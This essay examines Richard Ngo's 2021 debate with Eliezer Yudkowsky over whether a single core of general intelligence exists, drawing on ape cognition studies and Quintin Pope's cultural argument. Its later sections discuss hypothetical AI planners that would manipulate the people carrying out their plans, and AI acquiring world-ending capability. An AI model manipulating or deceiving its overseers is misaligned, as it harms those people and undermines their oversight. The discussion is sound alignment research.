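# Richard Ngo's challenge to Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a core of general intelligence

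## The 2021 dialogues and the claim in dispute

In September 2021 Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in writing how hard the alignment problem will be. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to learn and do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and the alignment problem is how to build one that does what its makers want, even after it becomes more capable than they are. Much of the debate was about why humans can do things as different as physics, engine design and political intrigue. They may use a single set of reasoning abilities for all of these, a core of general intelligence that can be applied to almost any domain, including ones its owner never trained on. Yudkowsky thinks something like this is true. He also thinks that an AI good enough at advanced science would probably acquire the core too, and the pursuit of goals along with it. Ngo is much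 less sure of these claims.

Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, and has written about the dangers of superhuman AI since the early 2000s. He and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which MIRI described as an attempt to warn the widest possible audience. Ngo worked on AI at OpenAI. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a forum page that collects the exchange, lists him as "now at OpenAI".

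Ngo and Yudkowsky debated by text on Discord, a chat service, in channels that MIRI had made for the purpose. Soares moderated, and several other researchers read along. The two men talked for more than three hours on 5 September and again on 8 September. After each session Ngo summarised both positions in a shared document, and Yudkowsky corrected single words in the summaries. They met again on 14 September. On 25 September Ngo set out his own case in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, because he had spent so much of the debate questioning Yudkowsky's views. MIRI's index of the series dates the last talk, on scientific reasoning, to 4 October 2021, but it was not published until the end of February 2022, when MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced the final posts. Rob Bensinger edited and posted the logs in *2021 MIRI Conversations*, changing little beyond typos, paragraph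 breaks and the order of some messages.

It is hard to extract a thesis from a chat log. Two months afterwards, Yudkowsky noted that he had come with things he wanted to say while Ngo had come with questions, so some of his own replies look evasive. He also asked readers not to present any one point as his main argument, because what he talks about depends on where the other person is stuck. In earlier years he had to argue that superintelligence was possible at all, but he said nobody should infer that its possibility was the centre of his thinking. He suggested that people write "Eliezer replied that" and leave out words like "main" and "key". When Ngo's summary called the search for high-scoring plans "the core concept" that people fail to grasp, Yudkowsky changed "the" to "a".

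Yudkowsky's other repeated correction concerned the word "will". He said he was describing what happens by default, if people go on building AI roughly as they do now, and not all possible minds. He said that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, one could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. He objected when Ngo attributed to him the claim that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", but accepted it once Ngo added "on our current trajectory". A coherent design for a brilliant scientist without general abilities would therefore not refute him, because he agrees that such designs exist. It would count against him if ordinary training produced such a scientist first.

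### Deep and shallow patterns

Yudkowsky introduced the subject by contrasting deep and shallow patterns. Shallow patterns are the many memorised regularities that work on problems close to the training data, while deep patterns are a few simple structures that carry over to unfamiliar problems. He regarded GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a vast collection of interacting shallow patterns. He used arithmetic to illustrate what it is like to grasp a deeper pattern. Some children see that 1 + 2 equals 2 + 1 and know at once that order never matters in addition, while others need to see it with apples and then again with money.

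Depth in this sense has little to do with size. On 14 September Yudkowsky said that the human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple, and that a very simple pattern can generalise across weak similarities. He was answering Ngo's suggestion that human goal pursuit survives in modern surroundings only because people can reflect on it, or because those surroundings strongly resemble the ancestral ones. Yudkowsky thought neither condition was necessary.

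Yudkowsky's favorite example was an AI trained to drive red cars and never shown a blue one. Training will find patterns for steering, braking and judging distance that are almost exactly the ones needed to drive blue cars. Even if the AI never drives a blue car, it has the ability, and a small alteration would let it use it. Developers can try to build a system that is able to drive blue cars but refuses to, but they can't expect a superb driver of red cars to lack the ability merely because nobody trained it on blue ones. When pressed on this point on 8 September, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to drive only red cars is possible in principle, but his claim was about the first red-car driver that training finds.

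The car example is an excellent explanation of what Yudkowsky means, but it is less effective as an argument, because everyone already knows that paint makes no difference to driving. Ngo wanted to find out whether designing a molecule and deceiving a colleague differ as little as a red car and a blue one, and the example assumes that they do.

Ngo and Yudkowsky briefly agreed on a test to tell deep reasoning from shallow. They would give a system a problem slightly outside its training data and see whether it failed. Yudkowsky wanted to illustrate this by saying that GPT-4 might learn to multiply 27 by 18 and still be unable to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. But he conceded that Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code, had already shown that those two abilities lie close together. A supposedly shallow kind of system was generalising further than that label suggested.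 In the October talk, Yudkowsky treated depth as a matter of degree. He thought that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, probably reasoned more deeply than the chess computer Deep Blue, and he described science as a mixture of some very shallow steps, many medium ones and an occasional very deep one, all of which a scientist needs. This picture is sensible, but it doesn't include a scale for measuring depth, so it leaves open how deep is deep enough to worry about.

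Ngo kept asking what the deep patterns were. Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer in October, when Ngo asked which mental steps it would take to invent nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky's list included throwing away the generalisations behind earlier answers, finding new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask and how to answer them. An inventor would have to do all this in unfamiliar domains, where nobody can simulate a billion practice examples. He chose these items partly because he hoped they would be useless to people building AI. He said that publishing a true theory of how to reach AGI would be harmful, and that an argument from a false one would be unsound. He also doubted that explanation would help much, and compared the insight to something people get only from doing the exercises.

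Those may be good reasons for reticence, but they leave the disputed core unspecified. Yudkowsky tried to get round this by telling Ngo that people who do not know what proving theorems involves will predictably imagine that abilities are more separate than they are. Ngo replied that ignorance can also have the opposite effect, because we tend to lump human abilities together as long as we do not know the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of separate visual and auditory regions in the brain would be more likely to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. Given that concession, ignorance by itself gives no reason to favour either one core or many separate skills.

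### Why the question mattered

Yudkowsky uses "pivotal act" to mean using the first AGI to stop anyone else from building a catastrophic one. His stock example, which he does not seriously propose, is to make self-replicating nanomachines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He held that every act strong enough to work needs the deep and dangerous kind of cognition, so an AI that could perform one would by default also be able to end the world. Ngo hoped that an AI could achieve a breakthrough in alignment research well before it was good at seeking power, which is less plausible if research and power-seeking depend on the same core.

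Ngo opened the first chat by granting that humans would find it very difficult to align arbitrarily capable AIs. Yudkowsky thought that a system as smart as a "village idiot", trained only on something like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He worried more about a system at Einstein's level. They disagreed about AIs between those two levels or slightly above Einstein's, and how much useful science such AIs could do before becoming dangerous.

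### The claim in five premises

Neither man set the claim out as a numbered argument. Rohin Shah of DeepMind did this for Yudkowsky's wider case about alignment, in the Alignment Newsletter (2022). The five premises below are a reconstruction too, limited to the part about a core:

1. Human science, engineering and scheming all draw on one core of general reasoning.
2. Gaining that core explains the jump from chimpanzee to human.
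3. An AI good enough at hard science will by default have learned the core.
4. The core brings goal-directed search with it.
5. AI will acquire the core over a short interval.

"Core of general intelligence" is Ngo's phrase for what, in Yudkowsky's view, humans have and chimpanzees lack. Yudkowsky talked more often of deep patterns or deep thought. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who commented on the debate, wrote of a "pit of generality", which is a different idea. He pictured the space of possible minds as having a pit in it, where an AI that comes close enough to the edge falls in and improves catastrophically. Someone could believe in a shared core without believing that there is such a pit.

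Yudkowsky made his boldest statement of the shared core when he corrected Ngo's summary of his view. Ngo had written that there is a deep connection between solving intellectual problems and taking over the world. Yudkowsky replied that intellectual problems are not special in this respect, and that chipping flint handaxes has the same connection by default if one learns to do it in a very general way. He added that people have a visual cortex but no car-design cortex, and still design cars. Ngo questioned how far general ability goes without help. In the October talk with Yudkowsky, he argued that domain-specific instincts and rules of thumb can achieve a lot. For example, anyone who wanted to beat the mathematician John von Neumann at football, art or music would benefit greatly from features built for those pursuits. The examples are fair, but none of them is a science, and Yudkowsky could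 accept all three. Yudkowsky's main evidence from nature is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, and Ngo attributed much of that difference to culture.

Yudkowsky's premise about hard science largely excludes formal mathematics. He thought it plausible, though not certain, that a shallow system could prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory, through breadth of memory and depth of search, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. Empirical science seemed to him much harder to do with a shallow system, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and often has to plan experiments. A machine that proved great theorems would therefore not count against his view, but a shallow machine that invented nanotechnology would.

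On 25 September, Ngo pointed out that several "grand challenges", including chess, had fallen to programs far less general than people had expected the task to require. He expected the same to happen in science. On 4 October he turned this into an argument with three steps. First, AIs will do research better than a village idiot before anyone builds AGI. Second, the village idiot nevertheless has the core of general intelligence. Third, the village idiot and Einstein have such similar brains that it would be a strange coincidence if narrow AI stopped improving precisely in the small gap between them. Yudkowsky rejected the first step because he suspected that AI without much general intelligence would get stuck below the village idiot's level.

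Ngo noticed that this was a real prediction, and the two tried to find a test for it. Ngo proposed giving people of low measured ability an economics textbook for a month and then asking them and GPT-3 the same questions. Yudkowsky did not think the result would be relevant, because he saw rearranging sentences about economics as having as little to do with scientific talent as a calculator's arithmetic. He also had a low opinion of peer review, so well-reviewed papers would not settle the question for him either. Ngo found this position reasonable but remarked that it made it harder to find predictions on which they disagreed. He had a point, because someone who counts neither fluent answers nor accepted papers as evidence needs to specify early what evidence would count.

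Ngo's regular counterexample on goals was GPT-3, which could do a range of reasoning tasks while showing little sign of having goals. On speed, Yudkowsky guessed that someone would be able to turn roughly human-level AGI into a world-ending one less than five years after it arrived, though he said he was less sure of this than of some of his other views. Ngo expected humans to smooth the transition by doing whatever the machines could not yet do.

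Some of the premises matter more than others. The chimpanzee comparison is evidence for a shared core, but someone could reject it and still believe that science and scheming rely on the same underlying ability in machines. Goal-directed search would make the core dangerous, and a short interval would deprive people of the chance to practise on weaker versions. If either of those two premises were false, Ngo's plan to use AI scientists for alignment work would look much better, even if a core existed. The five premises are far from independent, so it would be a mistake to give each one a probability and multiply them together. Anyone who learned that one small structure lies behind nearly all human thought would have reason to take the other premises more seriously.

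Ngo never claimed to have refuted any of this. When Yudkowsky suggested that he must be counting on some particular surprise about goal-directed reasoning, Ngo answered that he had in mind "a broad range of possibilities" in which Yudkowsky turned out to be wrong about it. Yudkowsky found this frustrating. He had already asked Ngo what knowledge, as opposed to ignorance, led him to think alignment should be doable. Ngo thought this demand came partly from the framing, because if survival requires a pivotal act, doom is the default before anyone makes a claim about minds. Doubts are a legitimate reply to a confident forecast even without a rival theory. They lower the confidence one should have in the forecast, but they don't show that the machines will be safe.

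In October, Ngo said that walking through what it would take to invent a science of nanotechnology made Yudkowsky's position feel more compelling to him, though he suspected that some of the effect came from a general feeling that intelligence is magic. A questioner in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations AMA Discussion*, an open session held after the last posts came out, quoted Ngo's overall verdict that Yudkowsky's core intuitions about intelligence were not too implausible, but also not "compelling enough to do as much work as Eliezer argues they do".

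## Whether one core explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans

The ancestors of chimpanzees and humans split about six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, yet only humans have built nuclear power plants. When Ngo and Yudkowsky talked on 8 September 2021, Yudkowsky explained this roughly as follows. Intelligence first rose for some ordinary reason, perhaps because mates preferred those who made better flint handaxes. Past a certain point, outwitting other humans became so valuable that selection strongly favoured the ability to model other minds. Our ancestors could also use this ability to model themselves, which made them reflective, and reflection helped their intelligence extend to matters far removed from making handaxes or outwitting rivals. All this happened on the same savannah, under the same pressure to leave descendants.

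Yudkowsky told this story after Ngo asked what separates an AI that plays chess at a human level from one that could colonise the galaxy. A little later, Ngo proposed measuring how much extra reward an AI that designs nanotechnology would get from starting to model humans, compared with becoming better at nanotechnology. If the answer is "very little", he argued, training would do little to favour manipulation. Yudkowsky replied that human abilities did not arise that way. Nobody ever had more children because of a nuclear plant, he said, but selection for making handaxes and scheming also produced the genes that let humans build nuclear plants. When they spoke again on 14 September, Yudkowsky made the same point with the Apollo programme, saying that "protein blobs" trained to run around the savannah also go to the moon.

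Yudkowsky's remark that humans have a visual cortex but no car-design cortex is part of the same argument. He first used it in 2008 against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training in many domains, with no transfer between them. If evolution had given us a separate ability for each kind of engineering, we should find brain areas specialized for them. Yudkowsky added that no other animal has evolved to search for iron ore, burn charcoal and make itself iron claws, though such claws would be useful. Ngo answered that some things, such as a spinning wheel, are easy for an engineer to make but very hard for evolution to produce. The absence of iron claws may therefore be better evidence about the limits of natural selection than about the minds of animals.

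It is hard to deny that something in the human brain is general, since people do physics with a brain that evolved before anyone did physics. This is decent evidence for a modest version of the first premise, but much weaker evidence for the second, because it doesn't show when the general part appeared. Chimpanzees might have most of it and lack something else that humans have.

Yudkowsky gave another version of the story to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, in the same series of conversations. In this version, brains manufacture a product called G, which stands for general intelligence, and a small amount of G is worth little. An investor in fast animals would have put money into cheetahs for millions of years and ignored humans, who overtook cheetahs only when they had enough G to build vehicles. On 5 November Yudkowsky added that general intelligence starts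 working when enough pieces "coalesce", and that this is why humans went so far down this path before other species had gone a tenth of the way.

Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for science, so a late start in science is no surprise. He also doubted that small amounts of G were useless. He thought human brains were also better than other animals' brains at controlling a body, and that a human brain in an elephant's body would beat ordinary elephants without using tools, perhaps after some practice. Yudkowsky found this strange and wondered whether their disagreement depended on it. It may well, because if better brains help early and in every domain, no special core needs to form. But neither man had data on elephants, and Christiano said he would change his mind if animals turned out to have better motor control than he thought.

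### Ngo's three differences

Ngo set out his rival explanation on 25 September, in the document that he and Yudkowsky then annotated. He thought a major change in the brain's underlying algorithms was unlikely, because human and chimpanzee brains are so alike and the change would have had to happen so quickly. He argued that we should therefore prefer an explanation that doesn't need such a change, if we have one, and he thought three differences were enough. Humans have bigger brains, three or four times bigger as he recalled. They have a range of small adaptations, mostly of motivation and attention, such as an infant's interest in speech and mimicry, that make them far better at learning from others. They also grow up in a rich culture, which includes deliberate teaching, as Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher who later founded the evaluation organisation METR, pointed out in a comment.

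On this account, chimpanzees have a fair amount of general intelligence but lack the small adaptations that direct it towards economically valuable skills. They never evolved these adaptations because their ancestors had no cumulative culture, meaning a body of knowledge that grows because each generation learns from the last with little loss. Without such a body of knowledge, being a good pupil brings little benefit.

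Ngo claimed that cultural accumulation is very sensitive to how faithfully each generation passes on knowledge, and a simple model shows why. If each generation keeps a fraction *f* of what its parents knew and adds a fixed amount *a* of its own, the stock of knowledge settles at *a*/(1 − *f*). If each generation keeps half, the stock is twice what one generation can discover. At 90 per cent it is ten times as much, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. A modest improvement in copying can thus greatly increase what a species knows, even if no individual gets better at discovering things. The model is crude, but it shows how a small change in brains could produce a large jump in results, as Ngo's argument requires.

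He concluded that because developers train AIs on human culture from the beginning, including vast amounts of language, later systems can't make a large gain by suddenly acquiring access to it.

This is a good argument, and I think its weakest part is the word "similar". Two brains can look alike under a microscope and still differ in some small feature that matters a great deal, and Ngo's own second difference is a set of such features. He has shown that a new algorithm is not needed if his three differences suffice, but experiments on apes would have to test whether they do.

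Yudkowsky did not offer a competing list. Ngo had suggested that Yudkowsky was extrapolating from the human case without an account of the underlying parts. Yudkowsky objected that he never sounds confident unless he believes he has a more detailed picture than the other person, and Ngo apologised for the inference. But Yudkowsky did not share this picture, or his other ideas about how to reach AGI. Others can't inspect the argument, so it can do little to persuade them.

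When Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in October, Yudkowsky argued that learning more specifics about intelligence would predictably move people towards his view. Ngo said that in this case it had moved him away from it. He used to find the analogy between the human explosion and a future AI explosion fairly compelling, but believed it less after thinking about how humans came to differ from chimpanzees.

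Yudkowsky granted that culture would not give AIs the same jump, but said that AIs will have advantages that brains lack. Brains "don't scale and mesh", he said, whereas one might run more and more of an AI, which would be like human communication "but squared". Ngo answered that it was quite hard at the time to make a neural network better by giving it more computing power while it runs. This objection is weaker now, because since OpenAI's o1 model of 2024, developers have routinely got better answers by letting models reason for longer. Carl Shulman, another researcher who commented on Ngo's document, worried that a lower error rate per step could have outsized effects in programming or strategy, because fidelity matters in long chains of reasoning as well as in culture. He also thought AIs might develop forms of "super-culture" that would not work with humans. These points don't dispute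 Ngo's account of human history, but they make it less reassuring about AI.

### The genomic bottleneck

Genes can carry only a limited amount of knowledge. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit into less than a gigabyte, while the brain has many trillions of connections. Each child therefore has to relearn most of what its parents knew. On 5 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that this genomic bottleneck helps to explain why humans are general. Ngo argued that if parents could hand down their knowledge directly, individuals would be much less capable of new tasks. He also thought that the bottleneck had made humans more agentic, meaning more inclined to pursue large aims over long periods, and Yudkowsky called this indisputable.

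Three days later, Ngo and Yudkowsky turned out to agree less than it had seemed. When Yudkowsky said that selection for making handaxes also brings along the genes for building nuclear plants, Ngo replied that this holds only if a creature has to keep learning new goals every generation. Yudkowsky answered "Huh???", and Soares had to explain that Ngo meant the bottleneck. Ngo then moved on, although this was one of his better points. Natural selection could not write instructions for making handaxes into the genome, so it had to produce a creature that could learn. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, can write an enormous number of specific skills straight into the network, so it is under much less pressure to find one small general solution. Yudkowsky had already allowed something like this on 5 September, when he said that a theorem-proving AI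 might generalise more slowly if its designers imposed nothing like the bottleneck.

However, the bottleneck can't explain the gap between chimpanzees and humans, because chimpanzees have a genome of about the same size and face the same limit. If the bottleneck made humans general learners, it ought to have done much the same for chimpanzees, and Ngo believes it did.

### Washoe and the species of born scientists

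Ngo predicted that chimpanzees would become useful workers if they had our adaptations for cultural learning and cooperation and grew up in a culture as rich as ours. He had in mind manual labour and plausibly operating machinery. Nobody has observed this in full. The nearest real case is Washoe, a chimpanzee whom Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised in Nevada from 1966 and taught American Sign Language. They credited her with roughly 130 signs. Ngo called the results from such chimpanzees "moderately impressive, although still very uncertain". He suspected a bias towards positive findings, but also thought that people would get much better results with more practice.

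Washoe had the human upbringing but not the human adaptations, so she tests only half of the prediction. Her failure to learn a machinist's skills doesn't count against Ngo, but it doesn't help him much either, since Yudkowsky would expect the same failure. It is easier to accept Ngo's complaint that ordinary comparisons set a human with years of schooling against an ape with none. He suggested comparing chimpanzees with feral children, though he admitted that abuse or earlier disabilities may explain much of those children's condition. Yudkowsky had given a different reason for caution on 8 September. He argued that human genes depend on certain things being present in a child's surroundings, and that a child who grows up without culture is a broken machine. He can hold this view and still believe in a core, but he has to concede that the core does not develop properly by itself.

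Ngo also imagined a stranger case, a species with exactly the general intelligence of a chimpanzee, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival. It would have evolved in an artificial world where the number of offspring depended on intellectual contributions. Ngo claimed that this species would do superhuman science, and would make progress in new fields much as a chimpanzee finds its way around an unfamiliar forest. He admitted that the thought experiment was "pretty weird", but he wanted people to notice how well animals fit their physical surroundings, and to wonder what an equally good fit to mathematics would look like.

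In October Yudkowsky said he had trouble even picturing such a species. He thought the example assumed that gradient descent could make a mind good at anything without giving it much general intelligence. I think he was right about the assumption. A new forest contains trees, slopes and fruit, like the old one, while a new science may need concepts that no earlier science had. If general intelligence is abstract reasoning about the unfamiliar, the species can't have only as much of it as a chimpanzee and also be brilliant at science. The example works for someone who already believes that such reasoning and general intelligence are separate.

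Ngo applied the same idea to AI. He predicted that if an AI had learned only to answer questions, and did so at a human level, getting it to match humans at a range of real-world tasks without specific training would be closer to teaching chimpanzees science than to teaching an adult human a new abstract subject. Barnes, commenting on a draft that Ngo and Yudkowsky later discussed, did not find this intuitive. Predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her much more alike than surviving in a chimpanzee society and doing science. Ngo answered that Yudkowsky's position was too strong for her point to support it, and Barnes replied that she was only disagreeing with Ngo, not defending Yudkowsky. Her doubt looks reasonable today, because models that learned mostly by predicting text have proved quite easy to turn into agents. However, developers gave those models extra training for this,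 and Ngo's prediction was about an AI without such training.

### What the experiments on apes found

In the best-known direct comparison, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call, Hernández-Lloreda and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging quantities or choosing a tool that works. Others were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution or following someone's gaze. On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right, and the orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children got about 74 per cent right, and both kinds of ape roughly half that.

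This is close to what Ngo's account predicts. Children who have not started school and have little language reason about objects no better than chimpanzees do, but they are already far better at learning from people. If humans were born with a stronger all-purpose reasoner, we would expect the children to do better on the physical tasks too. A defender of the core can answer that a toddler's brain is unfinished and that the core may develop later. That is possible, but by then the child has also had years of exposure to culture, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

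The children also had the advantage of having grown up among humans, who gave the tests. Russell, Lyn, Schaeffer and colleagues (2011) therefore used similar tests to compare apes from ordinary zoos and laboratories with apes that people had raised in a rich communicative setting. The apes raised by people did clearly better, especially at communication, and scored much like the children in the earlier study. Few apes have had such an upbringing, so the sample was small. Still, the result supports Ngo's view that an ape's rearing hides some of its ability. It is also some evidence against another of his ideas, that children's social skills come mainly from inborn adaptations.

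Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) emphasize his first difference. In their review, *Uniquely Human Intelligence Arose from Expanded Information Capacity*, they argue that humans can take in, hold and process more information than other animals, and that this general increase explains abilities that others attribute to a special faculty for language or social reasoning. Both had worked on an earlier experiment that illustrates the kind of evidence they have in mind. Ferrigno, Cheyette, Piantadosi and colleagues (2020) taught people and monkeys to put symbols in order and tested whether they would nest one pair inside another, like brackets in algebra. Children aged three to five did so spontaneously, as did adults in the United States and Bolivia. The monkeys did too, but only after additional exposure.

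If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, Yudkowsky and Ngo would both have to revise their views. Yudkowsky would be right that a general ability serves every domain, which is most of the first premise. But humans would just have more of an ability that monkeys already have, and the theory doesn't require a new algorithm. Ngo would be right about the continuity between species, but the small adaptations for learning from others that he points to would matter less.

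Research on apes has also made culture look less exclusively human. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy, Haun and colleagues (2024) gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a puzzle box that dispensed peanuts. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold a drawer open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. In three months, none managed it. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups to do it, and over another three months 14 others picked up the skill. Chimpanzees can evidently learn skills from one another that they fail to invent. Morgan and Feldman (2024) argue that other animals' traditions also accumulate but soon stop, and that human culture is special because it is open-ended. So the difference may again be one of degree, though with a very large effect.

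### Pope's argument from culture

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, developed the cultural explanation into an argument against the whole analogy. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he writes that animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it disappears when they die, and only the slow change in genes carries over. In his account, human culture let some of the learning survive, and because brains learn vastly faster than genomes change, progress sped up dramatically.

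He supports this with a rough calculation. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while evolution takes one step. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn becomes part of the shared culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The result depends on an update in a brain being worth at least one evolutionary step, which nobody knows how to check. But even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, culture would still advance about 100 times faster.

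Pope argues that AI training has no such hidden reserve. Developers don't run billions of steps of learning, delete the result and keep only a small change to the design. They usually train each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computing power than the one before. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together used only a ninth as much as the latest, so even perfect reuse of their training would not gain much. Pope concludes that if we understand what caused the human jump, and AI lacks that cause, we should not cite evolution when forecasting AI, even as an illustration.

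*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls this quite a leap. It argues that the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, because the mechanism in one case never applies exactly to the next. This objection seems right. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that we have only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and humans, and it would be odd to learn nothing from either. But Pope can retreat to a more careful claim and lose little. Once we know that the human jump had a particular cause, it is evidence for a jump in AI only to the extent that something similar is still to come in AI.

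The best answer to Pope is therefore to find something similar in AI, and one candidate is what a model learns while people use it. Deployed models do a great deal of reasoning, but most of what they work out for one user never changes the network that serves the next. This resembles the loss of an animal's knowledge when it dies. Yudkowsky sketched this possibility on 5 November 2021, before Pope wrote, in the same series as his discussions with Ngo. In his invented story, a technique that seems to improve training by 20 per cent lets another company's system keep learning as it runs and accumulate knowledge. This reserve of unused learning is probably smaller than the one that human culture released, since developers already feed some of their models' output back into training. Pope allows that AI could advance very quickly by other routes, for instance if AIs did AI research or sought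 out useful training data, but he expects a less abrupt change than the human one.

### Whether the capacity for culture is the core

If Ngo is right about the gap between chimpanzees and humans, a small set of adaptations for learning from others made farming, law, physics and everything else possible. That is close to what a core of general intelligence is supposed to be, so Yudkowsky could accept Ngo's history and say that Ngo has found the core and given it another name.

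I don't think this works, because the capacity for culture lets a creature absorb what others know, whereas Yudkowsky's core is supposed to let it discover what nobody knows. In October he asked who would invent a handaxe if nobody had ever seen one, and skill at copying can't explain that invention. In the arithmetic above, culture raises *f*, the share of knowledge that survives, but there is nothing to hand down if *a*, the amount each generation adds by discovery, is zero.

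The human record shows only the combined result, so we can't easily infer from it how much *a* rose after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Barnes suggested one way *a* could have risen without any new algorithm. Humans may be the least intelligent species that could start accumulating culture. Culture then supported a much larger population, and among billions of people the cleverest will be far cleverer than average. Ngo doubted that members of one interbreeding species could differ so much, at least at the top end, and Barnes replied that chance differences in development might be enough.

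For AI, the distinction matters more than the history. A model trained on human text starts with humanity's accumulated knowledge, as Ngo said, but it can get that head start only once. How much it can add to that knowledge is a separate question, which we can't settle by comparing humans with chimpanzees.

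## Whether doing science brings the pursuit of goals with it

An AI that adds to human knowledge has to choose what to try next. Yudkowsky thinks that choosing well, in hard enough problems, already takes most of what a mind needs to pursue goals in general. He calls the common element consequentialism, by which he means any process that searches, explicitly or not, for actions or plans whose predicted outcomes score highly, rather than the ethical theory of the same name. Ngo agrees that a large amount of consequentialism would be very dangerous, but he doubts that good science needs that much.

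### Searching for outcomes that score highly

In his 5 September conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky described the search in dry terms. One part proposes possible actions, another predicts what each would lead to, and a third scores the predictions. The search then returns an action with a high score. Yudkowsky avoided his usual vocabulary because he thought people who learn the word "consequentialism" tend to picture one particular mechanism, then invent a slightly different one that they believe escapes the problem. He compared them to inventors of perpetual motion machines, who answer each refutation with a more complicated design.

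Three days later, Ngo asked which part of a cat does the searching. Yudkowsky said that the visual cortex mostly recognises things, but the whole cat catches mice from many different starting positions, so something in it is effectively finding movements that end with a caught mouse. He said that little of this is planning, and that evolution and earlier failed hunts adjusted many parts of the cat's brain until they all helped it catch mice. Humans do more explicit searching, which he thought partly explains why humans have spaceships and cats don't.

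Mathematicians search in this sense when they prove smaller theorems on the way to a big one. Yudkowsky thought a machine might be able to do mathematics with little such search inside its neural network if an outer program directed it, as in DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero. Science requires more than mathematics does, because a machine scientist has to model the real world and plan experiments by searching for set-ups whose results will differ depending on which hypothesis is true. People also have to understand and judge the results, whereas a computer can check a formal proof.

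Shah and Yudkowsky later discussed how such a search might lead to plans for influencing people. Yudkowsky imagined a far larger version of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to plan in games, trained on video games, text and robot tasks. To do well at Super Mario Bros., it has to understand the Goombas, the small enemies that walk across the screen. If people affect some of its real-world problems, the same skill lets it work out their part and plan how to influence them, without anyone adding a separate urge to manipulate. Shah expected this to happen eventually, though perhaps not as quickly as Yudkowsky did.

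### The planner that solves only hypothetical problems

On 8 September, Ngo asked why a planning system could not be non-consequentialist about its plans, in the way that the visual cortex is non-consequentialist about the objects it recognises. Yudkowsky answered that this was like asking for water that isn't wet. He argued that a plan is a path through time to a chosen outcome, and would still be one even if a mindless time machine had produced it. He thought the danger comes from "the work you're trying to do", however the system does it.

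Ngo replied with a thought experiment about an AI that takes a situation and a goal and writes a plan to get from one to the other. Its users give it a hypothetical situation. The plan would work in that situation, but the AI isn't trying to bring about anything in the real world. In his later summary, Ngo described such an AI as doing consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist.

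Yudkowsky granted that the design made sense and might be somewhat safer, but he had several worries. Training might fail to produce a planner that cares only about hypothetical cases, just as natural selection failed to produce people who care only about leaving descendants. A plan that would kill or corrupt its readers in the imagined situation might do the same to its actual readers. And a user could enter the real world as the hypothetical one, so that the same planner, with nothing inside it changed, would be planning for the real world. Soares pointed out that many listeners would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed there is one, but said a single line of code could remove it.

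This argument is good support for claims about what the planner can do, but much weaker support for claims about what it will do, because someone still has to give it information about the real world and act on its answer. Yudkowsky thinks this matters little if the plan is strong enough to save the world, since nobody could check it. For example, an AI that designs nanomachinery might output megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms. Shah was more hopeful. He agreed that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning, but argued that a written plan can cause extinction only if the people carrying it out fail to realise that it would do so. He thought there was a fair chance that people could rely on such systems up to the level of intelligence needed for a pivotal act.

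Ngo wanted to make an AI's plans easier to check by limiting it to short, high-level ones. Yudkowsky said that he could write a perfectly safe program of that kind, which would print an instruction to Ngo to go and save the world. The risk depends on how hard it was to come up with a plan that people could use, so brevity alone doesn't make a plan safe. But people can sometimes check a short answer that they could never have found, and Yudkowsky's example doesn't address that case.

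Ngo also asked whether training could get a system to spend 99 per cent of its time on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that 1 per cent is lethal if the system is designing nanomachines. To be safe, he said, it would have to think about manipulation so little that it never finished the thought. He also doubted that an AI would divide its thinking according to the distinction that humans care about.

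### Ngo's case for understanding without agency

Ngo expected AIs to become strongly superhuman at understanding the world before they became strongly superhuman at seeking power. Shah's draft summary of the debate called such systems "narrow AI". Ngo asked Shah to change the term because he also meant quite general systems that fall short of world-destroying intelligence and agency. The version published in the Alignment Newsletter includes Ngo's correction.

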